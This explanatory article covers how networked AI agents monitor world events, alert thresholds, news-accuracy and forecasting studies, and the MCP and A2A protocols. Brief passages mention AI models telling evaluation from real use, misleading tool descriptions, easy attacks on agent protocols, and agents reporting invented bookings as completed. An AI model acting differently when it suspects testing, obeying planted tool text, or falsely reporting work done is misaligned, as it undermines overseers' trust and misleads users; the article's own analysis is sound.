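# Networked AI systems that continuously monitor world events: how they work, their benefits and their risks

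## What a networked, event-aware AI system is

A networked, event-aware AI system is a group of AI programs that exchange information over the internet and follow world events almost as they happen. The programs are networked if the output of one can reach another through any channel, and event-aware if they continuously take in new information about the world without waiting for a person to ask. Engineers can build either feature without the other, so a claim about the benefits or dangers of such a system should make clear whether it depends on networking, event awareness, or both.

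### Models, agents and live sources

Most of these programs contain a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) separates two phases of any machine-learning system. During training, developers run a large body of data through the network and adjust its numbers. Afterwards, people use the trained network on new input. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. A model with a March cutoff contains nothing about a port closure in June, and may well describe the port as open if a user asks about it. Newer versions have the same problem, because each takes months to prepare and its cutoff has already passed when it is released.

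The remedy is to give the model recent text while it is in use. The model can get this text through tools, which are programs it can call. It writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search query, and the software around it runs the search and returns the results as more text for the model to process. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent that looks up the harbour authority's notices can report the closure correctly even though nothing inside the model has changed. The information lasts as long as the text stays in the model's working input, or longer if the agent saves notes to a file. It is also only as reliable as its source, because a false notice reaches the model the same way a true one does.

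Several such agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Darius and colleagues observe that, as of December 2025, no software agent set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. A network of agents therefore starts from goals that people assigned, often in organisations that have never dealt with one another. The network can still behave in ways that none of them expected. The usual term is emergent behaviour, which means behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody could deduce from each component alone.

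### Four combinations

Neither "event-aware" nor "networked" has a sharp boundary. A chatbot with a search tool is not continuously aware of events, because it finds recent news only when a user asks and then goes idle. Continuous awareness requires a trigger other than a user, such as a new item in a feed or a heartbeat, which is a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals. Agents can be linked by direct messages or by a shared message board, meaning any place that many agents can read and write, whether or not it was built for that purpose. Agent protocols, the shared formats by which agents find and address one another, make linking easier, but a shared file is enough.

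| | No continuous awareness of events | Continuous awareness of events |
|---|---|---|
| **No link to other AI systems** | A language model on an offline laptop that answers from its training | A news assistant that watches one topic for one user and sends alerts |
| **Link to other AI systems** | A team of coding agents that split a software job into roles such as programmer and tester | Wildfire agents that pass satellite observations to other agents, which forecast the spread and plan the response (a proposed design) |

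The wildfire example comes from *Capability Internet* (2026), which proposes a network architecture for agents. One step in the example's plan acquires satellite images. The risk assessment and spread prediction steps then use the same merged data, and both send their results to the step that plans the response. The agents could still divide the work without the satellite feed, but they would be using an outdated map. The planning step also needs its link to the forecasting step to receive the forecast.

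The news assistant's place in the table suggests that it acts alone, but many assistants can have a combined effect. Suppose a million people each run one, and all the assistants pick up the same report in the same minute and recommend the same purchase. The effect on shops would resemble a coordinated campaign, even though nobody has linked the assistants. This is a correlated response, in which many agents act alike because they share information or a model, without exchanging messages.

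### Awareness of an event

The most widely used account of situational awareness comes from research on pilots. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, divides this awareness into three ascending levels: perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will come next.

Suppose a storm damages the cranes at a container port and the harbour authority closes it. An agent at the level of perception picks up the closure notice and the position signals of ships that have stopped outside the breakwater. Comprehension means relating these facts to somebody's goals. The closure matters to a car maker because one of the waiting ships carries gearboxes, and to an insurer because it has insured the cranes. Projection means working out what is likely to happen next. If the repair takes six days, the car plant will run out of gearboxes on the fourth,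 and ships will start to divert to the next port along the coast, where the yard will fill up too.

An agent can fail at one level even when it succeeds at the level below. It may receive an accurate notice of a planned maintenance closure but mistake the closure for an emergency, or it may recognize a real emergency but misjudge the repair time by a week. Second-level judgments depend on an agent's goals, which also affects what agents can usefully share. The notice means the same to every recipient, but the car maker's agent's judgment that an event is "serious" reflects its own goals and could mislead the insurer's agent.

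Critics of Endsley's concept of situation awareness have complained that it is circular, because investigators infer from a pilot's mistake that he lost awareness, then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. Judging AI agents only by their results creates the same problem. A better check is to stop the agent before it acts and ask it, for example, which port has closed, when it closed, and what is likely to happen next.

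### Self-knowledge, the other "situational awareness"

AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" in a different sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a system's ability to understand what it is, recognise its current circumstances and adapt its behaviour accordingly. One simple test is to tell the model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) arranges this ability in five levels: the system identifies itself as an AI, distinguishes between contexts such as testing and real use, understands how its developers trained it, reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, and finally predicts its own behaviour. A model could reach all five levels without access to news.

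Self-knowledge is the clearer name for this, and it leaves "situational awareness" free to mean the grasp of events. The benchmark *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, mixes the two senses. It groups causal inference about nearby events and replanning in a changing environment with the ability to judge whether the model is in deployment or under evaluation, so a total score for the group could reflect either ability.

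Researchers disagree about how much self-knowledge current models have. *The Reasoning Trap* credits leading models with solid self-recognition and an emerging ability to tell contexts apart. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence as conflicted. Models can describe facts about their training and recognise evaluations, but a model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it, and models failed the self-knowledge tasks in one of the studies that the review rates most highly for its methods. This dispute does not affect whether an agent can follow a port closure, which depends largely on a working feed and ordinary reading comprehension.

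### From the global brain to the internet of agents

People imagined a single network that would record the world as it changes before electronic computers existed. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of documentation science, described machinery that would record everything in the universe and everything people did as it happened, and would let a person in an armchair view any part of the record on a screen. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia with a large staff to keep its index current. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin focused on connections rather than records, and described a layer of thought and communication around the earth that he called the noosphere. The British physicist Peter Russell introduced the term "global brain" in 1982.

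Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, traces this history and treats the global brain as a metaphor for the network that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. He criticises the boldest version of the idea, in which Russell and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation tends to appear once a system has around ten billion well-connected parts, roughly the number of people on earth and, they thought, of neurons in a brain. Heylighen replies that the brain has closer to a hundred billion neurons, and that the comparison doesn't explain how or why the new level would arise. He also raises the problem of free riders, members that benefit from a group's efforts without contributing. Biologists think that separate organisms have rarely merged into larger wholes partly because free riders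 are so hard to control.

Heylighen offers mechanisms in place of the analogy. One is stigmergy, in which individual actions leave traces in a shared medium and those traces prompt further actions. Wikipedia grows this way, as editors see half-finished articles and improve them. Another is an algorithm he designed with Johan Bollen, which strengthens sequences of web links that readers often follow and eventually replaces each sequence with a single link.

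People did the thinking in that network, but the philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives AI systems the central role. She defines a global brain as an AI system that spans the planet, draws on much of the internet, adapts as its parts interact, and includes data centres, sensors and human users as its nodes. An organisation may control it, or it may pursue goals of its own. One of her examples, a "world-state sensor program" that would track pandemic risks, biological weapons, environmental hazards and cyber threats, is close to a networked, event-aware system. She expects problems because rival companies build the parts, and measures that control one company's product may do nothing to control how several products interact.

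Engineers have also taken up the idea, under the name "internet of agents". *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) describes three layers. The bottom layer provides computing power, data and tools. The middle layer lets agents find one another, communicate and form teams. In the top layer, agents organise their abilities into workflows for practical tasks. Much of this remains a plan. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) calls it a vision for future infrastructure and lists obstacles, including agents that change or disappear while others rely on them, and malicious agents that advertise abilities they lack.

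### Which claims allow a test

Some evidence counts against the numerical argument. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network populated by AI agents and, according to the study, the largest public one of its kind. The agents interacted in great numbers but barely adapted to each other. Their language changed little, feedback from other agents did not steer what they posted, and no agent stayed influential for long. Moltbook's size and traffic did not produce a collective, though a defender of the argument can always place the threshold higher.

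A second claim holds that a group of agents can amount to more than the sum of its members. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found a way to measure this. Ten agents running on the model GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. They exchanged no messages, did not know how many they were, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" with the same cut, the total overshoots downwards and the group swings back and forth, so the agents need to react differently from one another. Riedl's main measure takes how well the group's present error predicts its next error, and subtracts what each agent's guess predicts by itself:

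S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's error, Xₖ is the gap between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means the group as a whole carries predictive information beyond what the agents supply separately. The measure is conservative because information that several agents have in common is subtracted more than once.

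Riedl tested 600 groups of agents under three sets of instructions. Only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than chance would yield, so the evidence for emergence comes from the pooled tests, which were strongly positive. Groups settled into stable joint behaviour when each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, but not when agents had only personas or neither. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The experiment used only one guessing game, and Riedl cautions against reading consciousness into the result, since similar structure appears in very simple systems. The result is relevant to networks of agents because a shared signal was enough to couple the agents without any messages between them.

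Forecasts with dates can also be proved wrong. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extends a curve of accelerating innovation to a singularity around 2040, which he interprets as the passage to a global brain. Schneider expects a global brain within five to ten years of her paper, if one does not exist already. No observation could rule out that one already exists, because she allows that governments may run such systems in secret and that even specialists may be unable to tell where the network begins and ends. She declines to say whether there is one today.

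### The loop

Researchers can see a five-step cycle in which agents observe an event, interpret it, share their findings, act, and then observe the results of one another's actions. In the case of the port, a freight company's agent reads the closure notice and works out that forty containers will miss their ships. It posts the news and its estimate on a message board that other companies' agents read. All of the agents book lorries to the next port. An hour later the price of a lorry has doubled, and every agent observes the new price as a new event.

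The cycle can go wrong at the fifth step. An agent may treat the price as a sign that the closure is worse than the harbour authority has admitted and book more lorries, although most of the rise came from the agents' own bookings. The first two steps depend on awareness of events and the third on a link. The fifth can connect the agents even without a built link, through the kind of trace that Heylighen describes in explaining stigmergy. Without the message board, each company's bookings would still affect the others through the price of hiring a lorry.

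## How AI systems keep watch on world events

An agent detects an event in several steps. A person or device records the event, the agent collects the record, and software removes duplicates. The model then interprets what remains, compares it with what was expected, and decides whether to alert someone or act. Delays and errors pass from each step to the next, so an agent that checks the news every minute can still be hours behind if the news is published late.

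### From the broken crane to the alert

Suppose the storm breaks the port's cranes at 2.10 in the morning. A wind gauge on the quay recorded a dangerous gust a few minutes earlier, but its reading cannot show that a crane has broken. At 2.40 a crane driver posts a photograph on social media. The harbour authority publishes its closure notice at 3.00, and a news agency sends out a story at 3.20. Within the hour, position signals show that ships have stopped outside the breakwater. Freight prices move when the brokers reach their desks. A satellite will photograph the port at 10.30, if the cloud has cleared. The earliest sources are hard to interpret (the photograph could be years old), while the authority's notice is reliable but comes fifty minutes after the damage.

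The freight company's agent checks the authority's website and two news feeds at 3.12 and detects the closure, 62 minutes after the cranes broke. More frequent checks could have saved at most twelve of those minutes. To save the other fifty, the agent would have had to follow the crane driver's account, along with thousands of other accounts that almost never carry anything useful.

By 4.00 thirty websites have copied the agency's story. Deduplication software groups items with the same place, time and wording, so the model counts the thirty copies as one source. Without this step, each copy could increase the model's confidence in the story, even if it were a planted false report. The software can also remove too much. At 5.00 the authority changes "closed until noon" to "closed for six days" in an otherwise identical notice. If the software discards the new version as a copy, the system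 loses the most important fact of the night.

The model then has to extract which port has closed, when it closed and for how long, and connect this with the forty containers its owner is shipping there. It also needs an expectation to compare the news with. Surprise is often measured as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave the event beforehand. A closure on a calm day, with p = 0.001, carries about 10 bits of surprise. If a storm forecast had already raised p to 0.3, the same notice carries only 1.7 bits, and the agent could have warned its owner the evening before.

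An alert is worthwhile when the probability that the event is real exceeds C / (C + M), where C is the cost of a false alarm and M is the loss the alert would prevent. Suppose the closure would cost the freight company €20,000 if it did nothing. Waking the manager needlessly costs perhaps €50, so the agent should wake him at any probability above about 0.25%. Booking forty lorries needlessly costs €8,000, so the agent should not book them on its own unless the probability is above about 29%, even though far weaker evidence justifies an alert.

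### Timers, schedules and streams

The simplest trigger for a monitoring agent is the heartbeat, a recurring timer. In OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to a user's files, messages and tools, the heartbeat fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of login. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that each heartbeat tells the model to work through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with an agreed phrase and the software suppresses the reply. OpenClaw also suppresses a longer reply if it starts or ends with the phrase and the rest is no more than 300 characters. A short warning would therefore not reach the user if the model added the phrase to it.

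An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat makes 48 checks a day. If events are spread evenly over time, the next check comes an average of 15 minutes after an event, and at most 30. A million such agents make 48 million checks a day, or about 556 every second, most of which will find nothing. The agents can also miss things altogether. If a website shows a notice for only five minutes, an agent has a one in six chance of checking while it is up.

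Agents can learn of news sooner by sharing what they find. If n agents each check a source every 30 minutes, at times independent of one another, and the first to see an update tells the rest, the average wait is 30/(n + 1) minutes. That is 15 minutes for one agent and 3 minutes for nine. Sharing would not shorten the wait if all the agents checked at the same time, or if the source had not yet published anything.

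A scheduled job runs at a set time, such as a briefing at seven every morning. It often runs in a separate session, while a heartbeat continues an existing conversation. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a rival agent system in which the heartbeat has the full memory of the discussion and a scheduled job starts afresh each time. That makes the heartbeat better suited to a vague request such as "tell me if anything changes with the shipment". A scheduled job is better for an event with a known time, such as the release of inflation figures, because the agent can wake one minute afterwards. It is no use for an event whose time isn't known in advance, such as a storm. The Nous heartbeat also waits until the session is idle, so an agent in the middle of a long task checks later than its set interval.

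With a subscription, the source sends each new item to the agent as it appears. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android with subscriptions built in. Pop-ups and push notifications often vanish before an agent can check for them, so the system keeps them in a buffer. It can also stream data from the microphone, camera and motion sensors. Agents completed 75.6% of the work in 30 phone tasks on the modified system, compared with 54.4% on ordinary Android. The modified system also had several other new features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the streams.

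Subscriptions remove most of the waiting but give the system a flow of material to process. Ten thousand items a day is about one every nine seconds, so the system usually needs a filter that uses little compute to screen items before they reach the model. This filter can discard the wrong item. A broken subscription is also easy to overlook, because it looks the same as a day with little news.

An agent can run continuously without monitoring events reliably. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks in early 2026 and found that the agents' timers, called heartbeats and scheduled jobs, often failed to fire. People started most of the agents' actions. A software update during the study repaired some of the faults, but the researchers still did not see agents use the timers to pursue a goal unless someone had explicitly told them to. The software has had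 months of development since then, so the timers may well fail less often now.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

An agent might screen 10,000 signals a day for disease outbreaks, one of which comes from a real outbreak. The base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the agent screens, would then be 1 in 10,000. The agent might flag 90% of real outbreaks (its sensitivity) and wrongly flag 1% of everything else (its false-positive rate).

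On an average day the agent raises 0.9 true alerts. It also raises 1% of 9,999, or about 100, false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

P(real | alert) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates, so the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity. Catching every outbreak would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the alerts to be real while the agent still catches 90% of outbreaks, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless signals.

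Removing duplicates can sharply reduce false alerts. If the 10,000 signals cover only 2,000 separate stories, and the agent makes errors at the same rate per story, false alerts fall to about 20 a day and the share of real alerts rises to 4.3%. A second check helps even more. If another agent with the same error rates examines everything the first one flags from the original 10,000 signals, an average of 0.81 true alerts and one false alert remain. About 45% of alerts are then real, but the two agents together miss 19% of outbreaks instead of 10%.

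That calculation assumes that the two agents err independently. If they run on the same model and read the same article, whatever misled one will probably mislead the other, and the second check adds little. Linking agents therefore improves the alerts to the extent that the agents have different evidence or different weaknesses.

Alerts can be useful even when only 0.9% of them are correct. There are about 101 alerts a day, so if each takes five minutes to check, one person could check them all in a little over eight hours. One full-time job is a modest amount of work for catching nine outbreaks in ten. But it would be reckless to let the agent close a market or cancel flights based on an alert alone, since it would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

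### Knowing when to intervene

The false-positive rate in that example is invented, and measured rates are considerably higher for agents that follow a stream of events. In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ProactiveStream from 17 streams containing 4,539 events, drawn from fitness trackers, motion sensors in homes, and the activity logs of software projects. Three team members labelled every event and identified 729 moments when an offer of help would have been justified. The agent receives the events one at a time and must decide after each one whether to intervene, before seeing the next.

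An example from a software project shows why this is hard. On 23 June a developer asked for the exact steps that caused a crash, but the user who had reported it could not reproduce them. A week later someone else described the steps in a short comment. The comment looks routine by itself, but an agent that still has the June exchange in memory can infer that the team can now work on the bug.

Li and colleagues' own method keeps up to 100 events from the last 72 hours, daily summaries that a program checks against the original records, and recurring patterns. The agent may use a pattern only if it has held on at least three separate days and on at least half of the days when its trigger occurred. The expected behaviour must also be at least as common after the trigger as in general. This last condition is a base-rate test, used because if someone goes for a walk every evening, almost any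 afternoon event will appear to predict the walk. When the researchers removed these tests, performance fell in all three settings.

| Setting | Events | Justified interventions | Share of these the agent found | Share of its interventions that were justified | False-positive rate | False-positive rate with the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1,456 | 365 | 76.7% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 34.4% |
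| Home | 1,624 | 190 | 73.7% | 48.6% | 10.3% | 7.5% |
| Software | 1,459 | 174 | 89.7% | 40.1% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

The table shows this method's results with GPT-5.6 Luna and, in the last column, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. With Luna, the method reached an overall F1 score of 52.6%, higher than all five rival methods. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of opportunities found and the share of interventions that were justified, so it is high only if both are high. One rival found 97.8% of the opportunities in the fitness data, but only by intervening on 81% of the events that called for silence.

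More than half of the agent's interventions were unjustified in every setting, even though about one event in six called for an intervention. World events that matter to a particular user are usually much rarer. At the lowest false-positive rate in the table, 7.5%, an agent that screened 10,000 signals a day would raise about 750 false alerts. This estimate is rough, because developers can set an agent to intervene less often and ProactiveStream contains no world news. The scores also depend on who judges whether an intervention is justified. When a separate team labelled a sample of the events, the method's scores were similar for the fitness stream but lower for the home and software streams.

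### How accurately assistants report the news

Most tests of how well AI systems interpret current events use chatbots that answer a person's questions. The results are relevant to monitoring agents, which read and summarise articles in much the same way, although no person is there to notice a strange answer.

In one of the largest tests, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% and major inaccuracies 20%, so the 45% figure overstates how often the assistants got the events themselves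 wrong. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) reports similar results from a Polish replication.

The EBU compared the BBC's results with those from an earlier BBC study and found that the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, and nobody seems to have repeated the full international test with the new ones.

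Sourcing was also poor when the Canadian journalism professor Jean-Hugues Roy spent a month getting his news from seven chatbots. Every day he asked each one for the five most important events in Québec, with a link for each event. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and that the article matched the chatbot's summary in 142 cases, or about one in six of all links. This is a serious weakness in a monitoring agent, since its owner will often want to open the original before acting on an alert.

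In a May 2026 test, the startup Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, The Straits Times reported in *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, and 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional were the most likely to contain buried errors, so a confident tone is a poor guide to which alerts to trust. However, the startup graded the answers with its own AI model, which may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

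In the most recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to see how their answers changed over time. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation around the most sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current or missed policy changes. They also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

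Inconsistent answers are a much bigger problem in a monitor than in a chatbot, because the simplest way to detect a change is to compare today's answer with yesterday's. If the model gives an old benefit rate on Sunday and the correct one on Monday, the comparison shows a policy change that never happened. An agent can avoid this by comparing the documents themselves and using the model only to explain the differences.

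### Forecasts and the market price

An agent also needs accurate expectations, both to recognise a surprise and to predict what will follow. Forecasting tournaments measure this accuracy fairly directly, because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Its scoring builds on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points and extrapolated that AI would catch up in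 November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, which means that the test found no significant difference, not that the two are equally accurate.

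The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human results they are compared with stay the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

For every market question, the forecasters could see the market's price from ten days before the deadline. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying it, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

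The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the tools of the tournament entries, did much better when they were given the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. A market price reflects what many traders have noticed, so an agent that reads it benefits from their monitoring. Most local events have no market, so an agent must forecast them from the evidence alone.

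Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hides professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments to make copying harder. In spring 2026, 173 bots, most of them from outside developers, competed on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. The combined forecast of the best bots scored −1.25 against the combined forecast of the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in spring 2026.

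Metaculus also varied the size of the bot team. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Pooling a few good forecasts may therefore have helped a little, but accuracy declined as the team grew beyond ten, because the additional bots were weaker forecasters. A larger network of agents does not necessarily understand events better.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas had built the winning bot in under 150 hours. The human competitors were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. Even so, the result came sooner than some had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would pass its professionals by mid-2027, though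 that was for a different contest with a standard prompt.

Monitoring also requires conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. For example, the freight company wants to know how much its costs will rise if the repair takes six days. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a proper measurement is under way.

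### What agents see quickly, late or never

"Near-constant awareness" fairly describes how agents follow events that someone promptly publishes as readable text or numbers. An agent with a subscription can receive a price or an official notice within seconds, and one with a heartbeat can receive it within half an hour if the timer works. Foreign languages and obscure sources hinder agents much less than they hinder people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed the Pope's travels through Vatican newsletters for another. No ordinary company would pay someone to do that on the off chance that it proved useful. Startups already sell this kind of monitoring. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*,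 a founder says that the most advanced models can also formulate their own questions about the future.

These systems pick up other events late. They are particularly weak on breaking stories, because little has been written in the first hours and much of it may be wrong. Agents also have trouble with some pages that people can open easily. The forecaster who works with Preseen mentions sites that use JavaScript to build the page inside the browser. Some events take time to become visible, and checking more often does not help. The first cases of an illness may look like ordinary flu, and official statistics often describe a month that has already passed.

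Much information never reaches the open internet. Some of it is for sale, and the startup Mantic gives its forecasting system data from behind paywalls. But a port engineer may have doubts about a weld that nobody has written down, and a car maker will not publish how many gearboxes it has left. Connecting a million agents will not reveal such a fact if none of them has access to it.

Some agents do have access, however. The car maker's own agent can read the stock list, and an agent with permission to read notifications and use the microphone on the engineer's phone could pick up the conversation about the weld. The information a network of agents can gather therefore depends partly on what its members can see in private and pass on.

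## How AI systems find and message one another

The car maker's agent can share what it knows about the gearbox stock only if it can reach another agent, and that agent needs a way to tell who sent the message. Of the two most popular agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a tool, such as a database or a calendar, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets an agent hand a job to another agent. Agents can also leave messages without a protocol, on any page that one can edit and the other can read.

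### Connecting an agent to a tool

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed MCP in November 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to tools. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pairing, so ten applications and fifty tools need 500 connections. If they all support the same format, developers need to write only 60 pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool.

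Suppose the harbour authority runs an MCP server, a program that offers its records in this format. The freight company's agent connects and requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name and description. One tool might take a berth number and return the berth's current status. The model chooses a tool based on these descriptions and calls it like any other. Because the server's owner wrote the descriptions, a careless or dishonest one can mislead the model before it has used any of the tools.

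*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) reports that by 2025 hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had adopted MCP, and that its software package was downloaded more than three million times a week. Automated systems tend to download the same package repeatedly, so the download count doesn't show how many agents use the protocol.

### One request between two companies

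A2A is for cases where the other party is also an agent. Google published it in April 2025, and *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version, which the project finalised on 12 March 2026. For example, the freight company's agent might use A2A to hire lorries from a haulier whose agent it has never dealt with.

It first looks for the haulier's agent card, a file at a standard location on the haulier's website. If it doesn't know the website, it needs a registry (a directory of agents) or an address supplied by its owner. The card lists the agent's name, its provider, the jobs it can do, the addresses where it accepts requests and the ways to log in. The card can also include sample requests, which Ghumare compares to product copy because other agents read them to decide where to send work.

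Identity checks come next. Anyone can usually read the haulier's card, but the haulier can refuse requests without valid credentials, such as an access token it has issued to the freight company. The haulier can also add an optional cryptographic signature to its card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that this signature helps the recipient check that nobody has altered the card.

The freight company's agent then sends a message asking for forty lorries at the next port by noon. The haulier's agent may answer straight away or, for a longer job, open a task with its own ID. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". The haulier's agent can pause it to ask for missing information, such as the size of the containers, or for a further login. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

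In the meantime, the freight company's agent can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the haulier's agent an address to send them to. Ghumare warns that updates sent to an address can arrive twice. If the freight company's agent recorded a duplicate confirmation as a new booking, it would expect eighty lorries instead of forty.

The result, a booking confirmation, arrives as an artifact, which is A2A's name for whatever a task produces. A2A standardises cards, tasks, messages and artifacts but not payment, so the two companies have to settle the bill through an existing account or separate payment software.

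Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, with Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division among the founding members, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026. Ghumare counts more than 150 supporting organisations, but the foundation itself published the guide, and the number is weak evidence of how many requests agents send each other. Two agents that both support A2A may still fail to communicate. The recipient must treat a request that doesn't state a version as version 0.3, so an agent that accepts only version 1.0 will return an error.

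### What a verified identity leaves open

If all the checks succeed, the freight company's agent can reasonably treat the other party as the haulier whose website it visited. The checks don't establish whether the haulier has forty lorries, because the haulier wrote the card itself and the signature protects the card from alteration whether or not its claims are true.

The freight company's agent can't inspect the other agent either. A2A's designers assumed that a client would have no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but it means that "completed" is only the haulier's agent's own report. The freight company receives the same status whether that agent booked the lorries, misread the date or invented a booking reference.

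Errors can also accumulate even when every agent in a chain is correctly identified. If a job passes through four agents and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), assuming their errors are independent. The freight company deals with one card and one task, and may never learn that the haulier's agent passed the job to a subcontractor.

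Identity checks help against impersonation, which Kong and colleagues list among the main risks, along with leaks of private data and attacks that overload an agent. Their test attacks on MCP and A2A succeeded with little effort. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that an open network also needs vetting and governance. For the freight company, vetting could be as simple as asking for the lorries' registration numbers or ordering only two lorries at first. An agent identifier tied to a responsible person would at least give the company somebody to hold to account.

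### Direct links, coordinators and boards

One exchange needs a single link, but a large group may need a great many. In a group of n agents, each can pair with n − 1 others, and every pair has two members, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

Connecting every pair of 1,200 agents directly takes 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 connections. If the agents use a shared message board, each needs only one connection, for a total of 1,200. A new agent can then join with one connection to the board instead of the 1,200 it would need to reach every other agent directly.

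| Arrangement | Connections for 1,200 agents | Who can read a message | Effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Up to 719,400 | The sender and the recipient | The loss of one agent leaves the other links intact |
| Central coordinator | 1,200 | The coordinator and anyone it forwards the message to | The loss of the coordinator cuts off everyone |
| Shared message board | 1,200 | Every agent with access, including those that join later | The loss of the board cuts off everyone until they move to another page |

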